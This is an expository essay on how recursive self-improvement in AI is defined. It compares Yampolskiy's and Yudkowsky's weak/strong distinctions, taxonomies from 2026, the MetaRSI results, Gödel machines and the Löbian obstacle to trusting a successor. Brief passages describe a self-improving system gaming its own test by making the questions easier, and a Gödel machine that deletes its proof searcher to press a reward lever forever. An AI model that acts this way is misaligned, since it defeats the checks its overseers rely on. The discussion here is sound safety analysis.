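Whether gains are growing can also depend on how they are measured. Suppose a system's score on a test rises from 50% to 70% and then to 85%. Its gains shrink from 20 points to 15, but its error rate falls from 50% to 30% and then to 15%, so the share of remaining errors removed in each round grows from 40% to 50%. Yampolskiy similarly asks, when discussing how fast the process might go, whether to measure improvement in absolute terms or as a percentage of the system's current intelligence.

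The requirement also excludes a system whose improver is getting better while the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose a fixed improver gains 10 points in its first round, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, while an improver that revises itself gains 10, 8 and 6. The self-revising improver gains more than twice as much as the fixed one in the third round, but its gains are still shrinking, so it isn't recursive by Yampolskiy's stricter wording.

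Finally, the requirement makes it impossible to ask whether recursive self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, because any process that did would by definition not be recursive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "improver gain" when a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one, given the same starting system and the same budget. If these gains grow over time, the paper calls this "compounding", which needs evidence of its own. This is the better approach, because strong self-improvement then requires only that the improver becomes more capable, and whether the gains keep growing remains an open question.

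### How the taxonomies of 2026 differ

Yampolskiy sorted software mainly by how deeply it changes itself. Most taxonomies published in 2026 start instead from whether a change lasts beyond the current task and whether it alters the procedure for making later changes. A language model that corrects a draft improves its answer, but the correction is lost when the session ends. If an agent corrects its scaffold, the change remains for the next task, and later changes can build on it.

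*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) calls these cases local improvement and persistent system adaptation. It adds recursive development, in which a system changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its future updates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) uses nearly the same division. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also asks whether a change the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

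Han and colleagues put the idea into two equations:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

*φ*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

Here *x* is what the system has learned, *φ* is the improver, and *D* is the experience available in round *t*. In the first equation, the improver uses this experience to update *x*. In the second, a revision process *R* produces the improver for the next round. In ordinary learning, *φ* never changes. The process becomes recursive when the system uses the new *φ* to update *x* in the next round. *R* need not change in these equations, so a fixed program could do all the revising.

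Their example is a robot that learns to pick things up. The table shows the robot at each of their four levels of evidence and compares each level with Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

| What the robot does | Han and colleagues | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its grip during one attempt, then discards the adjustment | L0: task-local adaptation | No clear level |
| Learns from failed attempts and does better at later ones | L1: persistent capability gain | Weak self-improvement |
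| Notices that it lacks examples of objects slipping, changes how it collects training data, and keeps the new procedure | L2: inherited process revision | Depends on what the new procedure achieves |
| Learns more with the new procedure than with the old one, from the same start and with the same resources | L3: verified improver gain | Strong self-improvement only if the gains continue and grow |

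In each taxonomy, a robot that only gets better at gripping is not recursively improving itself. Han and colleagues place the robot at L2 when it keeps and uses a new procedure for collecting data, even if the procedure turns out to be worse, whereas Yampolskiy would call a change that doesn't help mere self-modification. A virus that rewrites itself has no obvious place among L0 to L3, because Han and colleagues consider only systems that learn or improve.

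They also disagree about what has to change. Yampolskiy expects strong self-improvement to replace the original algorithm with a completely different one. The robot could reach Han and colleagues' L3 by slightly adjusting how it chooses its training data, if the adjustment made later learning more effective. Conversely, a fixed search might find an entirely new way of controlling the hand. The robot's algorithm would then be fundamentally different, but Han and colleagues would count only a lasting gain in capability because its improver would be unchanged.

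*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) further divides recursion by why the improver gets better. It may have kept useful knowledge from earlier repairs, or an improved version of it may be better at revising itself. In the first case, a robot with a good record of past failures could become better at fixing new ones while running the same code, so a taxonomy based on code changes would leave out this improvement.

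The 2026 definitions also differ from one another. Chen, Wang and Qu reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed outside test. If successful grasps always remained the test, they would classify even the robot at L3 as "bounded self-refinement". Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, define recursive self-improvement much more broadly. A system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and to make further modifications, even if its improver does not get better.

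Many researchers seem to use the permissive meaning. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies and found that 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, but only 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Some systems are also hard to classify. Gong and colleagues mention a coding agent that rewrote its own scaffold and then scored higher on benchmarks. In their view, this counts as recursive development only if the new code affected how the agent made later updates, which a higher score doesn't show.

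Whether MetaRSI counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The 2026 system revises its data, scaffold and model, along with the policies that govern those revisions. In a test reported in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system's average score, while the original improver added 4.9 to the same system on the same budget. Over five rounds, the version that kept updating its improver gained 26.2 points, compared with 20.7 for the version that did not. But Liu and colleagues note that the gains shrank from round to round in both versions, and that the comparison did not include the resources used to update the improver.

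For Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the one-round test has the right form to show an improver gain, and it comes close to L3 in Han and colleagues' scheme. It doesn't show compounding, and MetaRSI doesn't meet Yampolskiy's requirement that improvements become more substantial over time. Zhang and colleagues classify virtually all current language models and agents as weakly self-improving, and wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly gone further. They count self-improvement as strong if the improvement mechanism itself has improved. By that criterion, MetaRSI gives some evidence of strong self-improvement, though only for one experimental system whose returns were already diminishing.

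## Where weak self-improvement ends and strong self-improvement begins

MetaRSI's improver got better while the gains it produced got smaller. Whether that counts as strong self-improvement depends on where the line between weak and strong lies. Yudkowsky drew one in 2002, thirteen years before Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and his criterion is only what happens to the improver, not the speed of the whole process.

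### The improver and the content base

Yudkowsky divides an improving process into an improver and a content base, which is what the improver works on, such as genes, knowledge or code. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver acts from outside and has a "roughly constant characteristic intelligence". Feedback occurs only within the content base, where one improvement makes others possible. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content base directly raise the improver's intelligence.

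Yudkowsky's examples of weak self-improvement are human evolution and human culture, so "weak" doesn't mean feeble. In human evolution, natural selection is the improver and our ancestors' genes are the content base. Each adaptation for intelligence or language made new designs possible and tended to increase the pressure for more intelligence, so development sped up. But natural selection itself still worked the same way, keeping whatever was useful at the time regardless of whether it would be useful later.

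In culture, human brains are the improver and knowledge is the content base. Knowledge grows faster and faster because what people already know helps them find out more. A chemist with a periodic table can make discoveries that a chemist without one would miss, but their brains are much the same. Yudkowsky thought that a change in the brain had started this growth, and that culture had not yet had time to change the brain significantly.

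Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that was strongly self-improving. This mattered to him because people might use the history of culture to predict how a seed AI would develop. Culture has had a powerful improver from the start, whereas a seed AI would begin with a very weak one that gets stronger. Its progress could therefore be slower than exponential (growth by a constant percentage per period) at first and faster than exponential later. He concluded that the analogy with culture sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how fast a seed AI would improve.

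Yudkowsky's February 2002 reply to Goertzel quotes an earlier wording of the definition, in which the improver in a weak process does not gain power "during the timespan considered". Whether a process counts as weak can therefore depend on the period chosen. Natural selection may have been a constant improver over the few million years of human evolution, but this is harder to say of the whole history of life, because evolution produced sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution combines genes.

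By July 2006, Yudkowsky still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but he had revised some of his earlier claims. He now called the growth of culture accelerating rather than exponential, and he was no longer sure that human evolution had sped up. He regretted saying that the elements of a content base interact "synergetically", a word he now considered a synonym for "magically". He had also written that a seed AI is strongly self-improving, but now said only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

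### Two cases that divide Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy

In Yampolskiy's weak level of self-improvement, the improver stays the same and its gains shrink. In his strong level, the improver itself gets better and its gains grow. A system whose improver stays the same but whose gains grow doesn't clearly fit either level.

Yudkowsky calls culture weak self-improvement because the brain stays the same, but culture doesn't fade as Yampolskiy expects weak self-improvement to do.

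Yampolskiy's and Yudkowsky's definitions can also differ over a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. Yampolskiy treats it as weak because its gains soon run out. In Yudkowsky's terms, its code is both the improver and the content base, so the first pass directly makes the improver faster. The process is strongly self-improving, though it stops almost at once, if speed is part of intelligence, but weak if only the quality of the changes matters, because the faster version finds much the same changes. Either reading fits Yudkowsky's definition. He did write that an optimizing compiler's improvements "are not self-improvements", but he was describing a compiler that works on other programs.

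### Strong does not mean fast

A small model shows why the improver and the pace of improvement are separate matters. Suppose that a system's gain in round *n*, counting the first round as zero, is

*g* = *s*(*uh*)ⁿ

Here *s* is the first gain, in points on some test. The factor *u* is how much better each generation makes the improver, so *u* = 1 means the improver never changes. The factor *h* is how much easier or harder further gains become for an improver of the same ability. It is above 1 if each discovery makes the next one easier, and below 1 if the easy gains come first. The table shows four cases with a first gain of 10 points.

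| Process | *u* | *h* | *uh* | First five gains | Total, however long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, fading | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 | Approaches 33.3 |
| Weak, accelerating | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 10, 10.8, 11.7, 12.6, 13.6 | No limit |
| Strong, fading | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 10, 8.4, 7.1, 5.9, 5.0 | Approaches 62.5 |
| Strong, accelerating | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 10, 10.8, 11.7, 12.6, 13.6 | No limit |

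When *uh* is below 1, the total gain approaches *s*/(1 − *uh*). For the weak, fading process, that total is 10/0.3, or 33.3 points. The strong, fading process loses opportunities at the same rate, but its improver gets 20% better each round, which nearly doubles the total to 10/0.16, or 62.5 points. Its gains still fade because a 20% better improver can't make up for a 30% loss of opportunities each round.

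The two accelerating processes have identical gains. In the weak one, which resembles culture as Yudkowsky saw it, the improver stays the same while the field gets easier, whereas in the strong one the improver keeps getting better while the field gets harder. Nobody could tell them apart from growth curves of any length. An improver swap could tell them apart by giving an early and a late improver the same starting system and budget. In the fifth round, the original improver would still gain 13.6 points in the weak process but only 6.6 in the strong one.

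The strong, fading process is a counterexample to a claim in LessWrong's entry *Recursive self-improvement*. The entry says that an agent can improve itself and get a linear series of improvements, but that if it can also improve its ability to improve, each step will yield exponentially more than the last. MetaRSI seems to be a real example of a strong, fading process. Its updated improver gained 7.2 points, against 4.9 for the original, so *u* was about 1.47 for that one update. But the gains shrank over the five rounds, so *uh* must have been below 1 on average.

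Even a strong process with growing gains can be slow. Suppose that programmers add 10 points per round to a seed AI whose own first gain is 0.1 points, and that the AI's gains grow by 8% each round. The AI would need about sixty rounds to contribute as much per round as the programmers do. Yudkowsky expected this kind of start, with people doing nearly all the work.

The model is too simple to use for forecasting, since *u* and *h* would change from round to round in any real system. Constant values also rule out anything faster than exponential growth per round. For strong self-improvement to grow faster than exponentially, as Yudkowsky says it can, *u* would have to rise or the rounds would have to get shorter. In *New report*, which introduces his later study *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he made "sustained reinvestable returns on cognitive investments" the key quantity. In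 the model, this roughly corresponds to whether *uh* stays above 1 as a system reinvests its gains in improving itself.

The model also assumes that people can agree on which changes belong to the improver and which to the content base. Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, gave reasons to doubt this.

### Baum's objection

Baum wrote to Yudkowsky in July 2006 that he saw no real distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. He started from the idea that the top level of an intelligent system may contain very little knowledge. One example was the auctioneer in a Hayek system, a type of program whose parts bid against one another. The auctioneer picks the highest bid without any information about how the bids were calculated. Another example was a module that tries alternatives, receives a simple measure of how well each one works, and keeps the best. Either could be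 fixed code.

The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that nobody could successfully run a centrally controlled economy, and Baum thought a mind could not have a very smart top level for basically the same reason.

Baum's next premise was that a fixed top level does not limit how intelligent a system can become. He argued that even if someone found a way to keep improving the top level, adding better modules beneath a fixed one would presumably produce an equally powerful intelligence. He thought evolution had worked this way. Bacteria already had a simple unit that chose the best alternative according to signals of pain and reward, and later evolution mostly improved the information that reached it. If so, a constant top level does not show that a process is weak, because the most intelligent systems might have one too.

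Baum argued that language let people pass on programs for thinking, which many others could improve over generations. He thought this was enough to explain the difference between human and ape intelligence. For example, people are much better than apes at working out what others believe and want, and Baum suggested that they developed this skill partly through bedtime stories and fiction. He also thought people became better at thinking when they discovered the axiomatic method, in which mathematicians derive results from a few stated assumptions. In his view, such improvements "fundamentally affect thought itself". Some of the knowledge that culture accumulates would then make the improver better, rather than only adding to the stock that a constant improver works on.

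Finally, Baum argued that evolution also gets better at evolving. It finds meaningful chunks of genetic program that it can combine in new ways, which makes later improvements easier to find. If he is right, both of Yudkowsky's examples of weak self-improvement involve feedback to the improver, the feature that was supposed to make self-improvement strong.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky questioned whether "top level" was a useful description of a brain, which seemed to him to have several centres. He also thought Hayek's argument proved less than Baum wanted. It suggests that the top level can't be as intelligent as the whole system, but that doesn't mean it must be simple. One could equally argue that planned economies failed because their top level was *too* simple.

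His main answer was that an AI can apply its whole intelligence to improving itself, so it doesn't much matter whether most of the work happens in the upper or lower layers, or which of them the AI changes.

Yudkowsky conceded more about culture. Evolution can add only about one bit of information to the genome per generation, so he found it plausible that people get much of their mental software from culture. But this software needs a brain that can run it. Telling people to try to falsify their theories may teach them something important about how to think, but carving the same words on a rock has no effect on the rock. Kanzi, a bonobo that learned to communicate with people, seemed to have picked up some parts of human thinking but would never be able to learn at a college level. Yudkowsky compared cultural lessons to instructions for pulling levers on a very complex machine that people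 did not build.

To show what culture can't do, Yudkowsky suggested that Baum try, by thought alone, to speed up his neurons from 200 to 200 million cycles per second or to expand his mind onto a hundred times as much brain. He admitted that this sounded unfair but considered it valid. Evolution designed both the brain's hardware and what he called its firmware, the built-in processes that people can't inspect or change. He argued that if the hardware leaves so much room for improvement, the firmware probably does too. "The further down you reach, the more power," he wrote, and he called this the idiom of strong self-improvement.

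They also disagreed about how hard it is to improve intelligence. Baum thought that writing the software for intelligence was NP-hard, which means that no known method reliably finds the best solution to large cases in a reasonable time. He thought this was why it had taken the combined effort of millions or billions of brains. Yudkowsky agreed that finding *optimal* intelligence is NP-hard, but he saw no sign that finding somewhat better intelligence is NP-hard too. In NP-hard problems, small improvements tend not to add up, because fixing one part breaks another. If every advance had been that hard, each equal step in human evolution should have taken exponentially more generations than the last, and he saw no such pattern in the record. This part of the argument is about *h*, not *u*. Even if Baum were right, an improver could become more capable while its gains got smaller.

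### What survives

Baum and Yudkowsky disagreed less about top levels than the tone of their exchange suggests. Baum argued that a system can become much more intelligent while its top level stays fixed, and Yudkowsky could accept this because he never limited the improver to a top level. In a Hayek system that works on its own code, the improver includes both the bidders that propose changes and the auctioneer that chooses among them. If the bidders propose better changes, the improver becomes more capable even though the auctioneer's code stays the same.

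Baum's point about culture is a stronger objection. Yudkowsky's examples of the rock and the bonobo show that cultural methods need a human brain, but they don't show that better methods leave a person no better at discovery. Statistics and controlled experiments have made people much better at finding out what is true, including which research methods work. If the improver is a person together with everything that person has learned, it has improved greatly over the past few centuries.

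Yudkowsky could call culture weak self-improvement only because he counted the brain alone as the improver. If statistics belongs to the content base, the improver stays constant while knowledge makes its work easier, so the process is weak but accelerating. If statistics belongs to the improver, the same history looks like strong, accelerating self-improvement. An improver swap can't settle this until somebody decides what to swap. A baby from ten thousand years ago, brought up today, would probably make as good a scientist as anyone else, which suggests that the brain has hardly changed. But a trained scholar from 1600 would do much worse in a modern laboratory than a trained scientist today.

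The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement holds only if we specify the improver and the period. Yampolskiy also draws the boundary at the brain when he discusses computer scientists who use increasingly capable software to build increasingly capable AI. He writes that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" as long as the scientists remain unenhanced. He classifies such teams of people and software as indirect recursive improvement, and reserves "direct" for a system that makes all the changes itself.

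Whether a language model system counts as weakly or strongly self-improving can depend on what is included in the improver. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes STOP, a program that rewrites its scaffold but leaves the underlying model fixed. Yudkowsky counted a brain that learns new ways of learning as weak if its basic mechanisms stayed the same. If the model corresponds to the brain and the scaffold to its learned methods, STOP is weak however good it becomes at rewriting scaffolds. If the improver is the model together with its scaffold, STOP could be strong. It would help if researchers said which layers had changed, since "the scaffold got better at improving scaffolds while the weights stayed fixed" is more informative than either label.

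Yudkowsky's claim that deeper changes bring more power is a plausible prediction, but not part of the definition. His hardware example shows only that a brain has a lot of room for improvement in one deep layer. Faster neurons might just let a person think the same thoughts in less time, which would shorten each round of improvement but leave *u* unchanged. Current systems provide a little evidence. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, SIA's researchers found that updating both the system's scaffold and its weights worked better than updating the scaffold alone. But this compares changing two layers with changing one, so it doesn't show that the deeper layer has more room for improvement.

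Deeper changes can also be harder to choose. A language model's weights are its deepest layer, and changing them may offer the largest gains. But the model can't make sense of its own weights, so they may also be the layer it is least able to improve deliberately.

### Does something always have to stay fixed?

If program A improves a system, program B improves A, and program C improves B, then no other program improves C, so it must either stay fixed or change itself. The same is true of the last program in a longer chain. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a formal design from the 2000s, can rewrite any part of its own code that it can prove worth rewriting. But even a program that can rewrite all of its code needs a processor to run it, and the way the processor executes code stays the same. Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he distinguished a machine's complete rules, which never change,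 from the lesser rules it learns.

A system can have fixed parts and still be capable of strong self-improvement, because Yudkowsky defines weak self-improvement by the improver's constant *intelligence*, not by constant code. If any fixed part made a system weak, every possible system would be weak and the distinction would be useless. Suppose an improver tries a thousand changes per round and keeps those that pass a fixed test. At first one change in a hundred helps, so it finds ten useful changes. After it has worked on itself for a while, one in ten helps, so it finds a hundred with the same test.

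Current systems often keep much more fixed than a single test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* describes the program that makes the improvements as almost always fixed, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop." *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classifies systems that search for better programs using an automatic evaluator as precursors to recursive self-improvement, because their outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely the same. This seems right mainly because of the rules for *proposing* changes. If the search got better at proposing changes, its improver would be more capable even with the same evaluator.

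Liu and colleagues describe several systems in which more of the improver can change. In Hyperagents, the agent that does the tasks and the agent that revises it can both be edited, though some rules for evaluating or accepting changes may be fixed. Hierarchical Self-Improvement has one component that changes another's strategy for improvement, but it keeps a fixed outer anchor. MetaSkill-Evolve revises the guidance for its own improvement process more slowly than it revises its skills, so it could look like weak self-improvement over a few tasks and strong self-improvement over many.

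AIDE² keeps its outer improver fixed during its main run while it improves the research agents. Its developers then tested one of these agents as an improver against the original, starting both from the same point. After three runs of 50 steps each, they finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, a difference too small to show which was better. So an improver can produce better research agents without those agents being better than it is at improving agents.

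Some people would require a system to control its own selection. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulated environment in which agents improve themselves. He excluded genetic algorithms because their agents survive according to an external measure they did not choose. He later wrote that a parent must have "sole authority" to judge its children, but admitted that this might not be achievable, since events beyond the parent's control might kill a child. Few if any current systems meet this standard. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, depends on external benchmarks and criteria designed by people, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

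Mahoney's condition is about a system's independence, which is different from the strength of its self-improvement. A system can become better at making improvements under a test it didn't choose, just as a student can get better at studying while someone else sets and marks the exams. Conversely, a system that judges its own successors might never get better at producing them.

A fixed test can still hold a system back. If it has 100 questions and the system already answers 98 correctly, the score can rise by at most two points, however good the improver has become. The test can also select the wrong successors. Suppose agent A scores 60 and its best descendant would score 65, while agent B scores 55 and its best descendant would score 75. A rule that keeps the agent with the highest current score would choose A and lose the better line. Liu and colleagues report that, in practice, an agent's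 current score can be a poor guide to what its descendants achieve. A program called HGM therefore estimates the potential of whole lines of descent when it decides which to explore, so its selection rule could favour better improvers even if the rule itself never changed.

A system that could freely rewrite its test could get a perfect score by making the questions easier, which is a good reason to keep part of the test out of its reach. For a similar reason, Samuel excluded the advantage in pieces from his checkers program's learning, since it defined the goal. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, improves its agents and evaluators together. To stop the evaluators from drifting, it checks each new one against known correct answers before it can replace an old one.

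## Formal models of a program that rewrites itself

Keeping part of the test out of a system's reach stops it from cheating, but also leaves a part that the system can never improve. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a different safeguard. A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that looks for improvements and the definition of its goal, but it must first prove that each change will serve its current goal better than carrying on without it. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The design is a piece of mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues describe such machines as notoriously difficult to implement.

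### How a Gödel machine works

The machine's first program has two parts. The problem solver acts in the world, and it can be any existing learning method, however poor. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the whole program, itself included. It reasons from axioms, statements that the designers write down and the machine accepts without proof. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the axioms describe:

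- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the environment, perhaps only as a set of probability distributions that it might follow;
- rewards and costs, including the cost of computing time;
- the starting program itself;
- the utility, which is the quantity the machine tries to maximise.

A typical utility is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

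*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the machine's last step, and E stands for the expected value.

The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one can write a proposed replacement program, called *switchprog*, and build a proof about it line by line. The instructions for adding a line allow only axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines and direct observations of the machine's memory. This rules out false steps, so checking a proof is trivial.

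The searcher is looking for a proof that ends in the target theorem:

*u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

If the machine does not switch, its present program keeps running and searching for other rewrites. If the searcher finds a proof with time left before *t*₁, the machine sets a "switch bit" to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. That program can overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

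The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. If it finds a way to double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, it only has to prove that the time saved over a long life exceeds the time spent switching. The rewrite would then make the improver more capable, at least in speed.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes that designers can express the utility formally and that the axioms never contradict one another. Under these conditions, every rewrite the machine makes after proving the target theorem is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the rewrite now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

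The proof is short, because the option of not switching already includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose rewrite A is worth 100, and by waiting the machine would find rewrite B, worth 130 after accounting for the delay. Then A does not beat waiting, and the machine can't prove that it does. If the delay would reduce B's value to 90, A beats waiting, and the machine should switch as soon as it can prove this.

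Despite its name, the guarantee does not ensure that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the result will be the best possible program. Consistency is also a weak condition, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the environment. A valid proof could then support a harmful rewrite.

The theorem removes the need for a separate program to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on. Schmidhuber describes all these levels as "collapsed into one". Because the utility covers the rest of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must account for all the later rewrites that the new program will make. A change to the solver and a change to the searcher must therefore pass the same test.

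The machine can replace its utility function too, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. It can also stop improving itself. For example, if pressing a lever forever earns the most reward, it may delete its proof searcher and press the lever.

### Useful rewrites without proofs

A Gödel machine has to ignore any rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Sometimes no proof exists, and sometimes the proof is too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, since engineers routinely adopt improvements without proof by trying a new program and keeping it if it works better.

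*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies "gates", procedures that accept or reject a proposed rewrite. A gate that accepts only proven improvements makes no false approvals, provided that its axioms are true, but it always misses infinitely many real improvements. This is because a computer can list everything that a fixed set of axioms proves, but no computer can list all the true improvements. Showing that a new program beats an old one may require showing that the old one would run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can do that.

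*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the more practical objection that proofs about an environment start from assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Proofs in pure mathematics don't have this weakness. Proofs about source code are closer to mathematics, so a machine could use them to show that a rewrite preserves some property of its code. They would help much less in showing that the rewrite will perform better in the world.

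### Trusting a successor

Even proofs about code become difficult when the code belongs to another reasoner. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a default action and takes a different one only if it can prove that the alternative will do at least as well.

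Suppose this agent considers rewriting itself as a slightly faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can tell from the code that its successor will depart from the default only when it has a proof. To conclude that the successor will act well, the agent must also show that everything these axioms prove is true.

Löb's theorem prevents this. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. Let X be the false statement 0 = 1. A system that proved its own soundness would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and so would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own soundness. If the agent adopted its soundness as an extra axiom, it could prove anything, including that its successor's default action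 is the worst one available.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change, so the obstacle does not arise from anything new in the successor.

The obstacle blocks the general argument for trusting a successor, but a direct proof about a particular rewrite may still work, such as one showing that a new subroutine gives the same outputs as the old one. The obstacle also doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites a Gödel machine makes, though there is a danger that it will make very few.

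### The procrastination paradox

Letting an agent trust its successors freely causes a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and decide again. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none presses the button.

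Each version relies on the next, and no version is the one that finally acts. A deadline would prevent this. One participant in a discussion titled *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the problem hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning fail in infinite situations. That objection is fair for real machines, which don't last forever, but the paradox is more useful for testing proposed solutions to the Löbian obstacle. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, and their system had almost the same paradox.

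An agent that uses standard set theory, with no added assumption of trust, does press the button. It can't prove that a later version will press it, so it acts now instead of making the bad rewrite that would leave the press to that version. The same limit also blocks many good rewrites.

The simplest of several partial ways round the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory, let *T*₁ add the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can justify a successor that uses *T*₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches *T*₀ and has to stop rewriting itself. A better construction uses an endless series of theories, each of which proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. One such statement is that, for every *n*, the AI does not destroy the world before step *n*. An agent can then justify rewrites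 indefinitely, as long as the statements it needs to settle have this form.

Another approach changes the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in agents that reason about themselves, and offers two alternatives that avoid this. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a forum post about this line of research, prefers to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and let everything beneath it improve. This makes the problem easier, but the program then cannot rewrite that level.

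*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system in which the source of a proposed change need not be trusted. A language model, a person or a search procedure can propose a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. Amin's working example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets programs change its rules. The checker accepts a rule that treats a number in front of other numbers as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because everything that worked before still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer. The system can also change its conditions for accepting changes, but only if the new conditions pass a similar check one level up. The proofs establish that a change does no harm in a specified sense, but its usefulness depends on the proposer.

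### Searching for programs and designing them

The Gödel machine's initial proof searcher uses brute force. It builds on a method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which tries all possible programs and gives shorter ones more time. For programs written in binary, each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. The search therefore takes roughly 2ⁿ times as long as the best program would take alone, where *n* is that program's length in bits.

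Theorists usually ignore this factor because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but in practice it makes the search far too slow. Schmidhuber writes that such factors typically far exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and a program of about 415 bytes is enough to reach that figure. A Gödel machine could replace the slow search with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow search to find a proof that the switch is worthwhile.

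The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, is Schmidhuber's extension of Levin's method to a series of problems. It stores each solution and spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent one and the other half on new programs, which may also reuse stored solutions. Candidate programs can change the probabilities the search assigns to different continuations, so the search can speed up with experience although its outer rule stays fixed. If the old solutions don't help, OOPS is only a small constant factor slower than a search without them.

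Neither method suits a task in which judging a behaviour takes the machine's whole lifetime, because the machine could test only one behaviour. The Gödel machine is meant to use proofs instead of such tests.

Yampolskiy calls these methods brute force and contrasts them with a system that has some scientific competence and uses it to design and test its own replacement. He writes that brute force is guaranteed to find a superior solution if one exists. This is too strong for the Gödel machine, which must also find a proof in time. A system that designs its replacement has no such guarantee, but it can ignore nearly all possible programs and work on those that address a known weakness. Nivel and Thórisson, whom Yampolskiy cites, argue that experiment is the only tractable way for a system to program itself. Yampolskiy considers the field's fundamental open problem to be whether any system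 can deliberately invent a more capable one.

Schmidhuber had already used experiments rather than proofs in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify the way it modified itself. From time to time, it measured the rate of reward since each change and undid any change that had not raised it. A change therefore got credit for later changes that it had made possible, so the method could select a better improver without proving anything. More recently, he co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* with Wang, Piękos and colleagues. The paper describes HGM, a program that approximates an optimal self-improving machine by testing coding agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also named after the Gödel machine but does not require proofs.

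### Programs that can read themselves

Zhang and colleagues ask what a program must contain to keep improving itself. They start with the quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine contains a template with a gap, and instructions that fill the gap with a quotation of the template and print the result. It can't contain a complete literal copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever.

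Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises the trick. For any procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. In practice, a programmer can write a program as if it already had its own source code. For example, if *f* turns each program into one that simulates it for at most *T* steps, then *e* simulates itself, and the step limit ensures that the simulation finishes.

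Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator *V*, which judges the simulated run, and a modifier *M*, which writes a changed program:

next version = *M*(*V*(simulation of the current version for *T* steps))

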